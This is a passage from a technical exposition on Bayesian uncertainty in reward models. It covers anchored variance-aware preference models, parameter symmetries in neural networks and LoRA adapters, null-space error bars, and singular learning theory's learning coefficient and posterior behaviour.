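$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y_w)+r(x,y_l)\big)^2,$$

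with a small positive constant $\eta$, which pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite values. They needed it because they combined several networks. Without it, each network can settle on its own constant for a prompt, and taking the median or minimum across networks becomes meaningless. If three networks happened to add 0, 10 and −10 to otherwise similar scores, the minimum would always come from the third network, and the other two might as well not exist.

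Centring is a convention and adds no information. In the two-response example, it sets $m=0$, so the variance of each reward goes to zero along with the variance of $d$, even though the data still don't determine whether the responses are good. Two excellent answers to one prompt and two terrible answers to another get the same average score, so a centred reward is useless for applying a fixed quality threshold.

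A threshold needs data about individual responses. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that models trained on such labels, for example whether a summary is factually accurate, don't have free constants at all. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, combine both kinds of data. Their model gives each response a mean reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ that represents disagreement among people, and the probability that the first response wins is

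$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ now denotes the standard normal distribution function. Comparisons leave this model with a free shift and a free scale, since multiplying every $r$ and $s$ by the same positive number changes nothing. The remedy is to ask of each response whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $t_1$ and whether it exceeds a high threshold $t_2$. If the probabilities of "yes" are $q_1$ and $q_2$, and $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

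$$s=\frac{t_2-t_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=t_1+s\,z_1 .$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response passes the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time. Then $z_1\approx1$ and $z_2=0$, so $r$ and $s$ are both about 1. A single threshold would fix the level of the rewards but not their scale, because multiplying every $s$ and every reward's distance from the threshold by the same factor would leave the pass rates unchanged.

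The proof assumes that the threshold answers and the comparisons reflect the same underlying quality. In the experiments on real data, the threshold labels came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, with cut-offs at chosen percentiles of their scores. The learned level and scale are therefore the judge's, and they match people's only as far as the judge does. When trained on the MultiPref dataset, the anchored model with labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 80.4% accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark, compared with 71.7% for a standard Bradley–Terry model and 73.2% for the same Gaussian model without anchors. On the PPE-P benchmark, it reached 58.2%, compared with 59.3% for the Bradley–Terry model. Some of the RewardBench gain may come from information about answer quality in the judge's labels, which the models without anchors never saw. The paper's simulation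 is a cleaner test of the theorem because the true values are known, and in it the anchored model recovered both the mean and the spread.

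## Checking which network weights the data leave undetermined

Two weight settings of a reward model can fit the comparisons equally well for different reasons. They may give the same reward to every possible response, and then it makes no difference to any prediction which one training happened to find. Or they may agree on the responses that people compared and disagree on others, in which case the choice between them is real uncertainty about new responses. The Fisher information is zero along the flat direction in both cases, so an analyst who finds a degenerate matrix still has to work out whether the degeneracy matters. (The undetermined constant for each prompt is a separate problem, because it changes the reward itself.)

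### Weights that give the same function on every input

The simplest redundancy is the order of the neurons. Swapping two hidden neurons, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the layer's output because the output is a sum over neurons. Five neurons have 120 possible orders, and ten have more than 3.6 million. If the prior treats all neurons alike, the posterior has an equally high peak for each order.

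Rescaling produces a continuous curve of equivalent weights. Many networks use the ReLU function, $\max(0,z)$, which satisfies $\mathrm{ReLU}(az)=a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $a$. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, illustrate the consequence with a network of two weights,

$$f(x)=w_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x).$$

The settings $(1,1)$, $(2,\tfrac12)$ and $(10,\tfrac1{10})$ all give the same function. A Gaussian prior gives smaller weights higher density, and among positive pairs with product 1 the sum of squares is smallest at $(1,1)$, so the prior makes this setting the most probable. The posterior still spreads along the curve of these pairs, because the data can't distinguish between them.

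If the network has more neurons than it needs, several neurons can also produce the same output as one. For example, a neuron whose two weights both equal 1 can be replaced with two neurons, one with both weights equal to $\sqrt{0.3}$ and the other with both equal to $\sqrt{0.7}$. These contribute 30% and 70% of the original output, and their squared weights still add up to 2, so the likelihood and the density of a Gaussian prior are the same for this split as for any other.

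*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists the weight redundancies of common network components, which carry over to larger networks built from them. In transformers, attention uses the query and key matrices only through their product, so inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between them leaves the output unchanged. For 64-dimensional queries and keys, this gives 4,096 flat directions in every attention head.

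An analyst who draws weights from the exact posterior and measures the spread of the resulting rewards doesn't need this check. A Gaussian over the weights can be inaccurate because it spreads along straight lines, while equivalent weights often lie on curves. In the two-weight network, the curve of weights equivalent to $(1,1)$ leaves that point in the direction $(1,-1)$. With a standard normal prior, a step of one standard deviation in that direction leads to about $(1.71,\,0.29)$, where the product of the weights is 0.5 and the network's output is therefore half that of the fitted one.

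Linearising the network removes this error. Near $(1,1)$ the product $w_1w_2$ is approximately $1+(w_1-1)+(w_2-1)$, and in this approximation the same step leaves the output unchanged. Roy and colleagues argue that the error explains why networks sampled from a Laplace approximation often fit their training data badly, while the linearised version does not. In their test with a fixed number of weights, the misfit shrank as more training data raised the rank of the curvature matrix, which supports this explanation.

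### The freedom between a LoRA adapter's factors

Developers often fine-tune a language model by freezing its weights $W_0$ and training a LoRA adapter, a product of two thin matrices:

$$W=W_0+BA,\qquad BA=(BR)(R^{-1}A)\ \text{ for any invertible } R .$$

If $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, $R$ has $r^2$ entries. A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 65,536 trainable weights. The freedom to choose $R$ makes only 64 directions in the space of these weights redundant, but they can still make an error bar unreliable.

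An adapter with two input features and one output computes the score $b\,(a_1x_1+a_2x_2)$. Only $x_1$ varies in training, and the fit gives $ba_1=1$ and $a_2=0$. The factors $b=1,\ a=(1,0)$ and $b=10,\ a=(0.1,0)$ assign the same score to every input. If we put a standard normal prior on each factor entry and linearise around the fit, $a_2$ keeps its prior standard deviation of 1 because the data carry no information about it. A response with $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$ then gets a score of 0 with a standard deviation of $b$, which is 1 for the first pair of factors and 10 for the second, although the two adapters are the same function.

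Laplace-LoRA, which gets error bars from an already trained adapter, is vulnerable to this problem. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) describes the method as placing a Gaussian with covariance $(F+\lambda I)^{-1}$ on the factors, where $F$ is an approximate Fisher matrix and $\lambda$ is the prior precision, and then linearising the model. The term $\lambda I$ penalises the entries of $B$ and $A$ equally, whatever their scales, so the result depends on which pair of factors training produced. One remedy is to choose $R$ so that $B^\top B=AA^\top$, which makes the factors as small as possible for a given product. The factors can then differ only by a rotation, which does not change their density under an equal-variance Gaussian prior. Another remedy is to put the prior on the product $BA$.

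The same problem arises in training. *LoRA-Muon* (Cesista, Simal and colleagues, 2026) reports that runs with the same product but differently scaled factors often diverge under standard optimisers. It derives an update that changes the product in the same way for every choice of $R$.

Doyle, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking*, use the freedom to choose $R$ instead of removing it. They fit a Gaussian with one noise level per rank component, so most choices of $R$ would take the distribution outside the permitted family. For a simplified version with distinct noise levels, they prove that the only remaining freedom is to reorder the components and flip their signs. With a 7-billion-parameter model, averaging over samples from this Gaussian reduced calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, on five of six question-answering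 benchmarks. The error fell from 29.0 to 17.5 percentage points on the hardest set of science questions, but rose from 3.2 to 6.9 on the sixth benchmark, BoolQ. Without sampling, the same adapters were about as badly calibrated as ordinary LoRA on the science questions, so the improvement there came from the averaging. The experiment does not show that the preferred components are the right ones for new kinds of input.

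### Weight variance that unlimited data do not remove

Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, derives the effect of these redundancies on the posterior for a network with one hidden layer of $M$ ReLU neurons,

$$f_w(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_{2,m}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_{1,m}^\top x\big),$$

where $x$ has $p$ entries and the weights have a Gaussian prior. The true function comes from a network of the same form with $M^*$ neurons. No smaller network can represent it, and no two of its neurons have parallel input weights.

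If $M=M^*$, the only equivalent weights are permutations and rescalings. The prior selects one balanced point on each rescaling curve, and Rügamer concludes that with unlimited data the posterior becomes an equal mixture of $M!$ points, one for each order of the neurons. The variance of a weight in this mixture measures how different the neurons are, and more data will not reduce it.

If $M>M^*$, neurons can also split. Each true neuron puts a crease in the function, along the inputs where its ReLU switches on. A wider network that computes the same function must have exactly the same creases, so any extra neuron either contributes nothing or shares a crease with a true one. Suppose $k$ neurons share the work of true neuron $\omega^*$, where $\omega^*$ collects its incoming and outgoing weights. At the lowest penalty, their weights are

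$$\omega_m=\sqrt{c_m}\,\omega^*,\qquad c_m\ge0,\qquad \sum_{m=1}^k c_m=1 .$$

Since all splits have the same likelihood and the same prior density, their probabilities depend on how much weight space lies near each of them. A neuron has $p+1$ weights, so the volume at distance $r$ from zero grows as $r^p$. Substituting $c=r^2$ gives a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for shares that sum to one:

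$$(c_1,\dots,c_k)\sim\mathrm{Dirichlet}(\alpha,\dots,\alpha),\qquad \alpha=\frac{p+1}{2}.$$

Rügamer takes this law from *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026). With five inputs and two copies of a neuron, $\alpha=3$, so each copy's share has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.19, however large the dataset. As the network gets wider, each copy's mean weight shrinks as $M^{-1/2}$ and its variance as $1/M$, but the uncertainty about the split as a whole remains.

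Suppose that, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the set of weights that compute one particular function $f^*$. Every member of this set gives the same output $f^*(x)$, so the variance of $f_w(x)$ goes to zero even if the covariance of the weights stays positive or diverges.

The experiments used five inputs, five true neurons, and networks with 5, 10, 20 and 40 neurons, on datasets of 64 to 16,384 observations. Rügamer trained each network several times from independent starting points and then drew posterior samples from each result, mainly with the No-U-Turn Sampler, a standard simulation method. The main results were as follows:

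- With five neurons, predictions converged to the true function as data accumulated, while the weight variance across neuron orders stayed constant.
- With spare neurons, the sampled shares closely followed the Dirichlet law for groups of 2 to 14 copies.
- With 40 neurons, uncertainty measured on the weights hardly changed between 64 and 16,384 observations, while uncertainty measured on the function kept falling.
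- A single run of the sampler rarely moved from one neuron order to another, on average less than once per run.

Standard convergence checks on the weights can fail even when separate runs have learned the same function, because different weights can compute it. One experiment trained a network on two tasks in turn, using a method to protect the weights that seemed important for the first task. Redundant neurons inflated the importance estimates about sevenfold, and correcting the estimates reduced the error on the second task.

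It is doubtful that the posterior shrinks to isolated points in the limit. With a prior of fixed width, it should keep some spread along each rescaling curve, and plots by Kobialka and colleagues show this spread in a linear network with one hidden neuron. In Rügamer's experiment, however, the variance within a single neuron order vanished. The Dirichlet law is also in doubt because it assumes equal-width neighbourhoods around all splits, but the likelihood may be flatter near some splits than others. Neither doubt affects the result for predictions, since the network computes the same function along the curve and across all splits.

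The assumption that the posterior concentrates on a single function is a more serious limit for reward models. The experiments met this assumption by using inputs that varied in every direction and outputs from a network of the right form. Preference data cover a small part of the possible responses, so many functions can fit them. Rügamer also notes that deeper networks have further redundancies that the theory does not cover.

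### Weights that agree only on the training data

Suppose a reward model scores each response as

$$r=w_1\times\text{length}+w_2\times\text{quality},$$

in standardised units, and that length and quality are equal for every response in the training data. If two compared responses differ by $\delta$ in length, they also differ by $\delta$ in quality, and the log-odds of the choice are $(w_1+w_2)\,\delta$. Unlimited comparisons determine the sum of the weights, say $w_1+w_2=1$, but provide no information about the difference $w_1-w_2$. The settings $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(3,-2)$ all fit perfectly. The first rewards only length, the second only quality, and the third penalises quality.

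Give the weights independent standard normal priors. Their sum and difference are then independent, each with mean 0 and variance 2. For a response with length $L$ and quality $Q$,

$$r=\frac{L+Q}{2}\,(w_1+w_2)+\frac{L-Q}{2}\,(w_1-w_2).$$

With unlimited data the sum equals 1 and the difference keeps its prior distribution, so

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=\frac{L+Q}{2},\qquad \mathrm{SD}(r)=\frac{|L-Q|}{\sqrt2}.$$

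A response with length 3 and quality 0 has a predicted reward of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2.12, which gives a 95% interval from −2.7 to 5.7. A response with length and quality both equal to 1.5 has the same predicted reward and a standard deviation of zero. (The formula has no constant term, so these rewards are margins over a response with zero length and quality.)

An ordinary trained model would show no sign of the problem. Gradient descent changes both weights by equal amounts at every step, because they affect the training predictions identically, so their difference keeps its initial value. If both start at zero, they end at $(0.5,0.5)$ and the long, worthless response scores 1.5. If they start at $(0.6,-0.6)$, they end at $(1.1,-0.1)$ and the same response scores 3.3. The two models give the same score to any response like those in training.

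Only comparisons in which length and quality differ by unequal amounts can reduce this uncertainty. Until someone collects them, the prior sets the width of the error bar, as it did for a single reward in the two-response example. Roy and colleagues show that the same happens in the linearised Laplace approximation for a large network, where all the spread in the null space of the curvature matrix (the directions that the matrix maps to zero) comes from the prior.

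### Rank, and the part of a prediction that the data miss

The Fisher matrix of a full network is $F=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,g_ig_i^\top$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the reward difference for compared pair $i$ with respect to the weights. It has the same form as the matrix for a linear head, with $g_i$ replacing the feature difference. The rank of $F$ is the number of linearly independent gradients, and its null space contains the directions orthogonal to all of them. In the length-and-quality example, every $g_i$ is a multiple of $(1,1)$, so the rank is 1 and the null direction is $(1,-1)$.

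For a large network, the rank by itself is uninformative. A model with 7 billion trainable weights and 100,000 comparisons has a rank of at most 100,000, so we know without computing the rank that more than 99.99% of the directions in weight space are null. Some of these directions are symmetries, some could be informed by more comparisons of the same kind, and some, like length minus quality, would need different comparisons.

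It is more useful to ask how much of a particular prediction depends on the null space. Let $g$ be the gradient of the reward difference for a new pair, and $g_\perp$ the part of $g$ that lies in the null space. If $g_\perp=0$, the training data determine the new difference to first order. Otherwise, with independent priors of standard deviation $s$ on the weights, an uncertainty of $s\,|g_\perp|$ would remain even if people repeated the same comparisons forever. Its size follows from dot products of gradients:

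$$|g_\perp|^2=g^\top g-k^\top K^{-1}k,\qquad K_{ij}=g_i^\top g_j,\qquad k_i=g_i^\top g,$$

where the sums run over a linearly independent set of training gradients. The matrix $K$ has one row per comparison instead of one per weight. In the example, take $g_1=(1,1)$ for the training data and $g=(3,0)$ for the response with length 3 and quality 0. Then $K=2$ and $k=3$, so $|g_\perp|^2=9-\tfrac92=4.5$, and the square root is again 2.12.

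Continuous symmetries don't affect this calculation, because moving the weights along a symmetry changes no reward, so every gradient, old or new, is at right angles to that direction. To test whether a null direction is a symmetry, the analyst can compute its effect on the rewards of a wide range of unlabelled responses. If any reward changes, the direction represents real uncertainty. If none change, it may be a symmetry, although a finite set of responses cannot prove it. The size of $g_\perp$ still depends on how the network's weights are scaled, as in the small adapter with $b=1$ and $b=10$, so the analyst has to balance the weights before computing it.

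Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024), in *Bayes without Underfitting*, build an approximate posterior from this null space alone. They prove that the linearised network then has zero variance on the training data, and positive variance on a new input if adding its gradient raises the rank. The full matrix is too large to store, so their algorithm projects onto the null space of one batch of data at a time and cycles through the batches until the result converges. They applied it to vision transformers with 28 million weights. Zero variance on the training data is reasonable for nearly noise-free labels, such as those of clean images, but not for human choices. A reward model's error bar should therefore include both $s\,|g_\perp|$ and the uncertainty in directions that the data constrain only noisily.

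### Small eigenvalues and exact flat directions

The eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix measure how much information the data provide in each direction. A zero eigenvalue means there is no curvature in that direction, while a small positive one means the data narrow the posterior slowly there. This difference matters when deciding whether to collect more data.

Change the example so that length and quality are only almost equal. In each compared pair, let the difference in quality vary with standard deviation 1, and let the difference in length depart from it by an independent random amount with standard deviation 0.1. The eigenvalue along $(1,-1)$ is then about 0.001 per comparison, a few hundred times smaller than the eigenvalue along $(1,1)$. The standard deviation for the response with length 3 and quality 0 now depends on the number of comparisons:

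| Comparisons | Length and quality always equal | Length and quality almost equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

Treating the small eigenvalue as zero would give an error bar of 2.1 in both columns. That is about ten times too wide in the second column, which uses 100,000 comparisons.

In numerical calculations, a weakly informed direction can look the same as an exactly flat one. Miani and colleagues note that the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue easily exceeds a million in deep networks. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so a small eigenvalue can be lost in rounding error, and the numerical rank depends on the cutoff below which the analyst treats eigenvalues as zero. Higher precision helps, and so does repeating the calculation on larger samples. The total information along a weakly informed direction grows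 in proportion to the number of comparisons, while along an exactly flat direction it stays at the level of rounding error.

Even an exactly zero eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix does not prove that a direction is flat, because the matrix describes only the curvature at one point and misses higher-order behaviour, as in the earlier $w^3$ example. Watanabe's learning coefficient accounts for this behaviour. An invertible Fisher matrix also does not rule out separate sets of weights that give the same outputs, such as those produced by reordering neurons. One can check a suspected symmetry directly by applying the whole transformation, for example by multiplying the adapter's factors by $R$ and $R^{-1}$, and confirming that the rewards stay the same to within rounding error.

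### Canonical parameterisations

When the redundancy is a known symmetry, an analyst can sometimes remove it by choosing one representative from each set of equivalent weights. The earlier example of *Canonical Bayesian Linear System Identification* shows in detail how this restores the Gaussian limit. The model describes a hidden state $x_t$ that responds to an input $u_t$ and produces an output $y_t$:

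$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t,\qquad y_t=Cx_t+Du_t,$$

with random noise added to both equations. An observer sees only inputs and outputs. Any invertible matrix $T$ gives another description of the same system,

$$A\to T^{-1}AT,\qquad B\to T^{-1}B,\qquad C\to CT,$$

with matching changes to the noise, just as $R$ gives another pair of factors for the same LoRA adapter. The standard form therefore has a singular Fisher matrix. One canonical form fixes $B$ to be zeros followed by a single one, and fixes every row of $A$ except the last. For one input, one output and an eight-dimensional state, this reduces 81 parameters to 17. The 64 that disappear are the entries of $T$. With matching priors, any quantity that $T$ leaves unchanged has the same posterior in both forms.

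The canonical form satisfies the Bernstein–von Mises theorem only if the input is sufficiently varied, the noise covariances are known and the state dimension is correct. If the assumed dimension is too large, redundant directions reappear and the Fisher matrix is singular again. If it is too small, no parameter value is correct.

The simulations agreed with the theorem. As the observed sequences grew from 105 to 495 steps, the posterior's contours became elliptical and lined up with the Fisher prediction. The canonical form produced up to nearly a thousand times as many effective posterior samples per second as the standard form. Averaging the standard form's parameters gave a useless, almost constant predicted output, because the average fell between the posterior's peaks. A simulated system with poorly balanced dynamics was still identifiable, and its parameter errors were only somewhat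 larger than those of a well-balanced one.

A single LoRA adapter has a similar canonical form, the singular value decomposition of $BA$, which is unique up to signs when the singular values are positive and distinct. If the adapter's rank is higher than the task needs, some singular values are zero and their singular vectors are undetermined, as happens when the state dimension is too large. No canonical form can resolve the length-and-quality example, because $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are different reward functions and choosing one would mean guessing what people want.

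## What the posterior looks like at a singular fit

A canonical form removes a known symmetry, but the Fisher information can still lose rank at particular weights, for example where one factor of a product is zero. The posterior near such weights does not approach the Gaussian of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed since about 2000, describes large-sample Bayesian inference in this situation. It replaces the parameter count with two numbers, the learning coefficient $\lambda$ and its multiplicity $m$, which measure how much of parameter space fits the truth almost perfectly.

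These two numbers determine how well a model explains and predicts data on average. The error bar for any one reward depends on the posterior itself, so the two numbers don't determine it. In a model with only two weights, we can work out both the posterior and the error bar by hand.

### The divergence and its zero set

Let $q(y\mid x)$ be the distribution that generates the data and $p(y\mid x,w)$ the model's distribution at weights $w$. The theory starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them,

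$$K(w)=\mathbb E_q\!\left[\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x,w)}\right],$$

which is zero where the model reproduces the truth and positive elsewhere. The standard results assume that at least one such $w$ exists. In a regular model there is exactly one, $w_0$, and near it $K(w)\approx\tfrac12(w-w_0)^\top I(w_0)(w-w_0)$. With $n$ observations, the log-likelihood relative to the truth is $-nK(w)$ plus random fluctuations. Leaving out the fluctuations gives a posterior proportional to $e^{-nK(w)}\pi(w)$, which is a Gaussian if $K$ is quadratic and the prior is flat.

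Now take the model

$$y=abx+\text{noise},$$

where the noise is standard normal, $x$ has mean square 1, and $a$ and $b$ have independent uniform priors on $[-1,1]$. Suppose that $x$ in fact has no effect on $y$, so the truth is $ab=0$. The divergence between two unit-variance normals is half the squared difference of their means, so

$$K(a,b)=\tfrac12a^2b^2,\qquad \nabla^2K=\begin{pmatrix}b^2&2ab\\2ab&a^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

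The zero set consists of the $a$-axis and the $b$-axis, which cross at the origin. On the $a$-axis, the only nonzero second derivative is $a^2$, so the Hessian has rank one and the axis is a flat direction. At the origin, the Hessian is zero.

On either axis away from the origin, there is one curved direction and one flat one. This count fails at the origin, where the axes cross. Filan says in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a 2024 interview, that there are weights one can change in one way or in another, but not in both at once. Along the diagonal $a=b=t$, the divergence is $\tfrac12t^4$, which no quadratic approximation can reproduce.

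This model is also the smallest possible LoRA adapter, with one number in each factor, when the frozen weights need no correction. If people choose with log-odds $ab\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in a feature, then $K\approx\tfrac18a^2b^2\Delta^2$ for small $ab$. Results in Lin (2010), *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, imply that the two versions have the same λ and $m$, because bounding $K$ above and below by multiples of the same sum of squares determines both.

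### λ and m as a measure of volume

Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability of the weights with $K(w)<\varepsilon$. Under Watanabe's conditions, for small $\varepsilon$,

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\Big(\log\frac1\varepsilon\Big)^{m-1}.$$

In a regular model with $d$ parameters, the region is an ellipsoid whose width is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Its volume is therefore proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, which gives $\lambda=d/2$ and $m=1$. If $K$ has only $d'$ curved directions and the rest are exactly flat, $\lambda=d'/2$. A smaller $\lambda$ means more of parameter space fits almost as well as the best parameters.

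For the product, $K<\varepsilon$ means $|ab|<\delta$ with $\delta=\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. Integrating over the square gives

$$V=\delta\Big(1+\log\frac1\delta\Big),$$

so $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $m=2$. The region is a cross whose arms have a width proportional to $\delta/|a|$ or $\delta/|b|$, and the logarithm comes from integrating $1/|a|$. For $\delta=0.01$, the cross holds 5.6% of the prior probability. A regular model on the same square, with $K=\tfrac12(a^2+b^2)$, has a disc instead, which holds 0.008%.

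### Changing variables to a product of powers

The product model is convenient because $K$ is already a product of powers. Most divergences are not, but a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, the resolution of singularities, covers every analytic $K$ (one that equals its own power series near each point). Around each point of the zero set, a suitable change of variables $w=g(\xi)$ turns the divergence, and the prior density multiplied by the Jacobian, into

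$$K=\xi_1^{2k_1}\cdots\xi_d^{2k_d},\qquad \pi\,|g'|=b(\xi)\,|\xi_1^{h_1}\cdots\xi_d^{h_d}|,$$

with $b(\xi)>0$ and whole-number exponents. Several such changes of variable may be needed to cover the zero set. Within each one,

$$\lambda=\min_j\frac{h_j+1}{2k_j},$$

and $m$ is the number of coordinates that attain the minimum. (Coordinates with $k_j=0$ don't count.) The model's λ is the smallest value that occurs anywhere on the zero set, and its $m$ is the largest multiplicity among the places where that value occurs.

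In the regular case $K=a^2+b^2$, for example, substituting $a=u$ and $b=uv$ where $|b|\le|a|$ gives $K=u^2(1+v^2)$. The factor $1+v^2$ lies between 1 and 2, so it doesn't affect the exponents. The area element is $|u|\,du\,dv$, so $u$ has $k=1$ and $h=1$, which gives $\lambda=(1+1)/2=1$, the expected $d/2$ for two parameters. In the earlier example with $d=w^3$, $K$ is proportional to $w^6$, so $k=3$, $h=0$ and $\lambda=\tfrac16$. The product model has $k=(1,1)$ and $h=(0,0)$, so both coordinates give $\tfrac12$, and $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $m=2$, as before.

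*Evidence bounds in singular models* (Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer, 2020) derives the rule with elementary probability. If $\xi_j$ has a density proportional to $\xi_j^{h_j}$ on $[0,1]$, then $-\log\xi_j^{2k_j}$ is exponential with rate $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$. So $-\log K$ is a sum of independent exponential variables, and $K<\varepsilon$ when this sum exceeds $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. A very large sum is most likely to come from the variables with the smallest rate, $\lambda$. If $m$ of them share that rate, the chance that the sum exceeds $t$ is proportional to $t^{m-1}e^{-\lambda t}$ for large $t$. Substituting $t=\log(1/\varepsilon)$ gives the volume formula.

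The same paper describes Watanabe's analysis of a one-neuron network, $y=a\tanh(bx)+\text{noise}$, when the true function is zero. The divergence is $a^2b^2$ times a positive function of $b$. Changing variables from $b$ to absorb that function gives the product form, so the network also has $\lambda=\tfrac12$.

### The evidence and the prediction error

The evidence is the probability that the model gives to the whole dataset after averaging over the prior. Statisticians use it to compare models. Since $e^{-nK}$ is close to 1 where $K$ is well below $1/n$ and negligible where $K$ is far above it, the average of $e^{-nK}$ over the prior scales like $V(1/n)$. Watanabe proved that this survives the random fluctuations:

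$$-\log p(\mathcal D_n)=nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O_p(1).$$

Here $L_n(w_0)$ is the average negative log-likelihood at a true parameter, and $O_p(1)$ is a random term that stays bounded as $n$ grows. In the regular case the complexity terms reduce to $\tfrac d2\log n$, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for choosing between models.

For the product model the average over the prior reduces to a one-dimensional integral, so one can check how accurate the leading terms are. With $n=10{,}000$:

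| Case | λ | $m$ | Leading complexity terms | Exact value, noise averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular model, $K=\tfrac12(a^2+b^2)$ | 1 | 1 | 9.2 | 8.8 |
| Product model, truth $ab=0$ | ½ | 2 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Product model, truth $ab=0.5$ | ½ | 1 | 4.6 | 4.7 |

Applying the formula for regular models with a parameter count of two would understate the evidence for the product model by a factor of several hundred.

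The prediction error follows from the evidence. Watanabe showed that the expected divergence between the truth and the model's averaged prediction for the next observation equals the expected increase in $-\log p(\mathcal D_n)$, beyond the unavoidable noise, when one more observation arrives. The increase in $\lambda\log n$ is about $\lambda/n$, so

$$\mathbb E[G_n]=\frac{\lambda}{n}+o\!\left(\frac1n\right),$$

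compared with $d/(2n)$ in the regular case. For the product model at $n=10{,}000$ this is 0.00005, which corresponds to an error of about 0.01 in $ab$. The result applies to predictions averaged over the exact posterior. Murfet and colleagues note that a single maximum-likelihood or MAP fit has an error of $C/n$, where $C$ equals $d/2$ in regular models but is generally larger than λ in singular ones. They also tested approximations on small networks, freezing the early layers and treating only the last one or two as uncertain. The Laplace approximations had errors at least ten times those of the other methods, which included posterior sampling. These were toy networks in 2020, with at most 18 uncertain weights.

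Some rewards can remain very uncertain even when $\lambda/n$ is small. In the earlier length-and-quality example, the data inform only one combination of the weights, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and the prediction error falls as $1/(2n)$, but the error bar on the long, worthless response stays wide however large $n$ gets. The prediction error is an average over comparisons like those in the training set, and a developer who optimises against the reward model soon reaches responses unlike those.

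The evidence formula also implies that the posterior can move abruptly between different kinds of solution as $n$ grows. Suppose one region of parameter space fits worse than another by 0.001 per observation but has a λ smaller by 5. The worse-fitting region holds more posterior probability as long as $0.001\,n<5\log n$, or up to about 54,000 observations. If a reward model could learn either a simple rule or a more accurate but more complex one, a small dataset could put nearly all the posterior on the simple rule, and an error bar computed there would not include the complex one.

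### The posterior of the weights and of their product

In the product model, the posterior for a single weight $a$ narrows at only a logarithmic rate in the number of observations $n$. With noise averaged out and $n$ large, the variance of $a$ is approximately $1/(\log n+1.27)$. Its standard deviation is 0.58 under the prior, 0.31 after 10,000 observations and 0.23 after 100 million. In the limit, the posterior concentrates at the crossing because the cross is widest there.

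The model's predictions depend only on $u=ab$. The product of two independent uniform variables on $[-1,1]$ has density $-\tfrac12\log|u|$, and $e^{-nK}$ becomes $e^{-nu^2/2}$, so

$$p(u\mid\mathcal D)\propto-\log|u|\;e^{-nu^2/2},\qquad |u|<1 .$$

This is a Gaussian multiplied by a factor that is infinite at zero, but the area under the curve is finite. After 10,000 observations its standard deviation is 0.0090, compared with 0.0100 if the prior on $u$ were flat. As with the redundant neurons earlier, the data determine the prediction well but not the weights. With real data, the exponent contains $(u-\hat u)^2$ instead of $u^2$, where $\hat u$ is the least-squares estimate.

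A Laplace approximation needs a posterior with a peak, so we replace the uniform priors with standard normal ones. With noise averaged out, the peak is at the origin, where the data contribute no curvature, so the approximation is the same as the prior. Drawing $a$ and $b$ from it gives $u$ a standard deviation of 1, which is about 110 times too wide. Linearising the model instead gives a standard deviation of exactly 0, because the gradient of $ab$ is zero at the origin.

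Sampling noise makes the second failure less likely. If $\hat u=0.01$, which is typical for $n=10{,}000$, there are two peaks, at $a=b\approx\pm0.1$. Linearising at either peak gives a standard deviation of 0.010, which is about right, but drawing the weights from the Gaussian there still gives a standard deviation of 0.35. A near-zero gradient of a reward difference at the fitted weights is a warning sign, because the linearised error bar will be close to zero whatever the true uncertainty.

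*On Higher-Order Geometric Refinements of Classical Covariance Asymptotics* (Amir and Ghosh, 2026) derives an explicit formula for the leading term of the weights' covariance in singular models where the transformed divergence is a sum of powers, one for each coordinate. The formula covers the $w^3$ example but not a crossing, where the coordinates multiply each other.

### When the true product is not zero

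Suppose instead that the truth is $ab=c$ with $c$ not zero. The zero set is then a hyperbola, which has no crossing. At every point on it, the Fisher information is zero along the curve and positive across it, so it has rank one, and $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $m=1$. More data make the posterior band around the curve thinner but not shorter. With $c=0.5$, $|a|$ can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1 no matter how many observations there are.

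The factor $-\log|u|$ is smooth near $u=c$, so it barely changes the shape of a narrow peak there. The posterior for the product therefore approaches a Gaussian with variance $1/n$, as the Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives for a model whose only parameter is $u$. The singular Fisher matrix causes no problem here as long as the analyst reports $u$, but at a crossing no choice of coordinates makes the problem regular.

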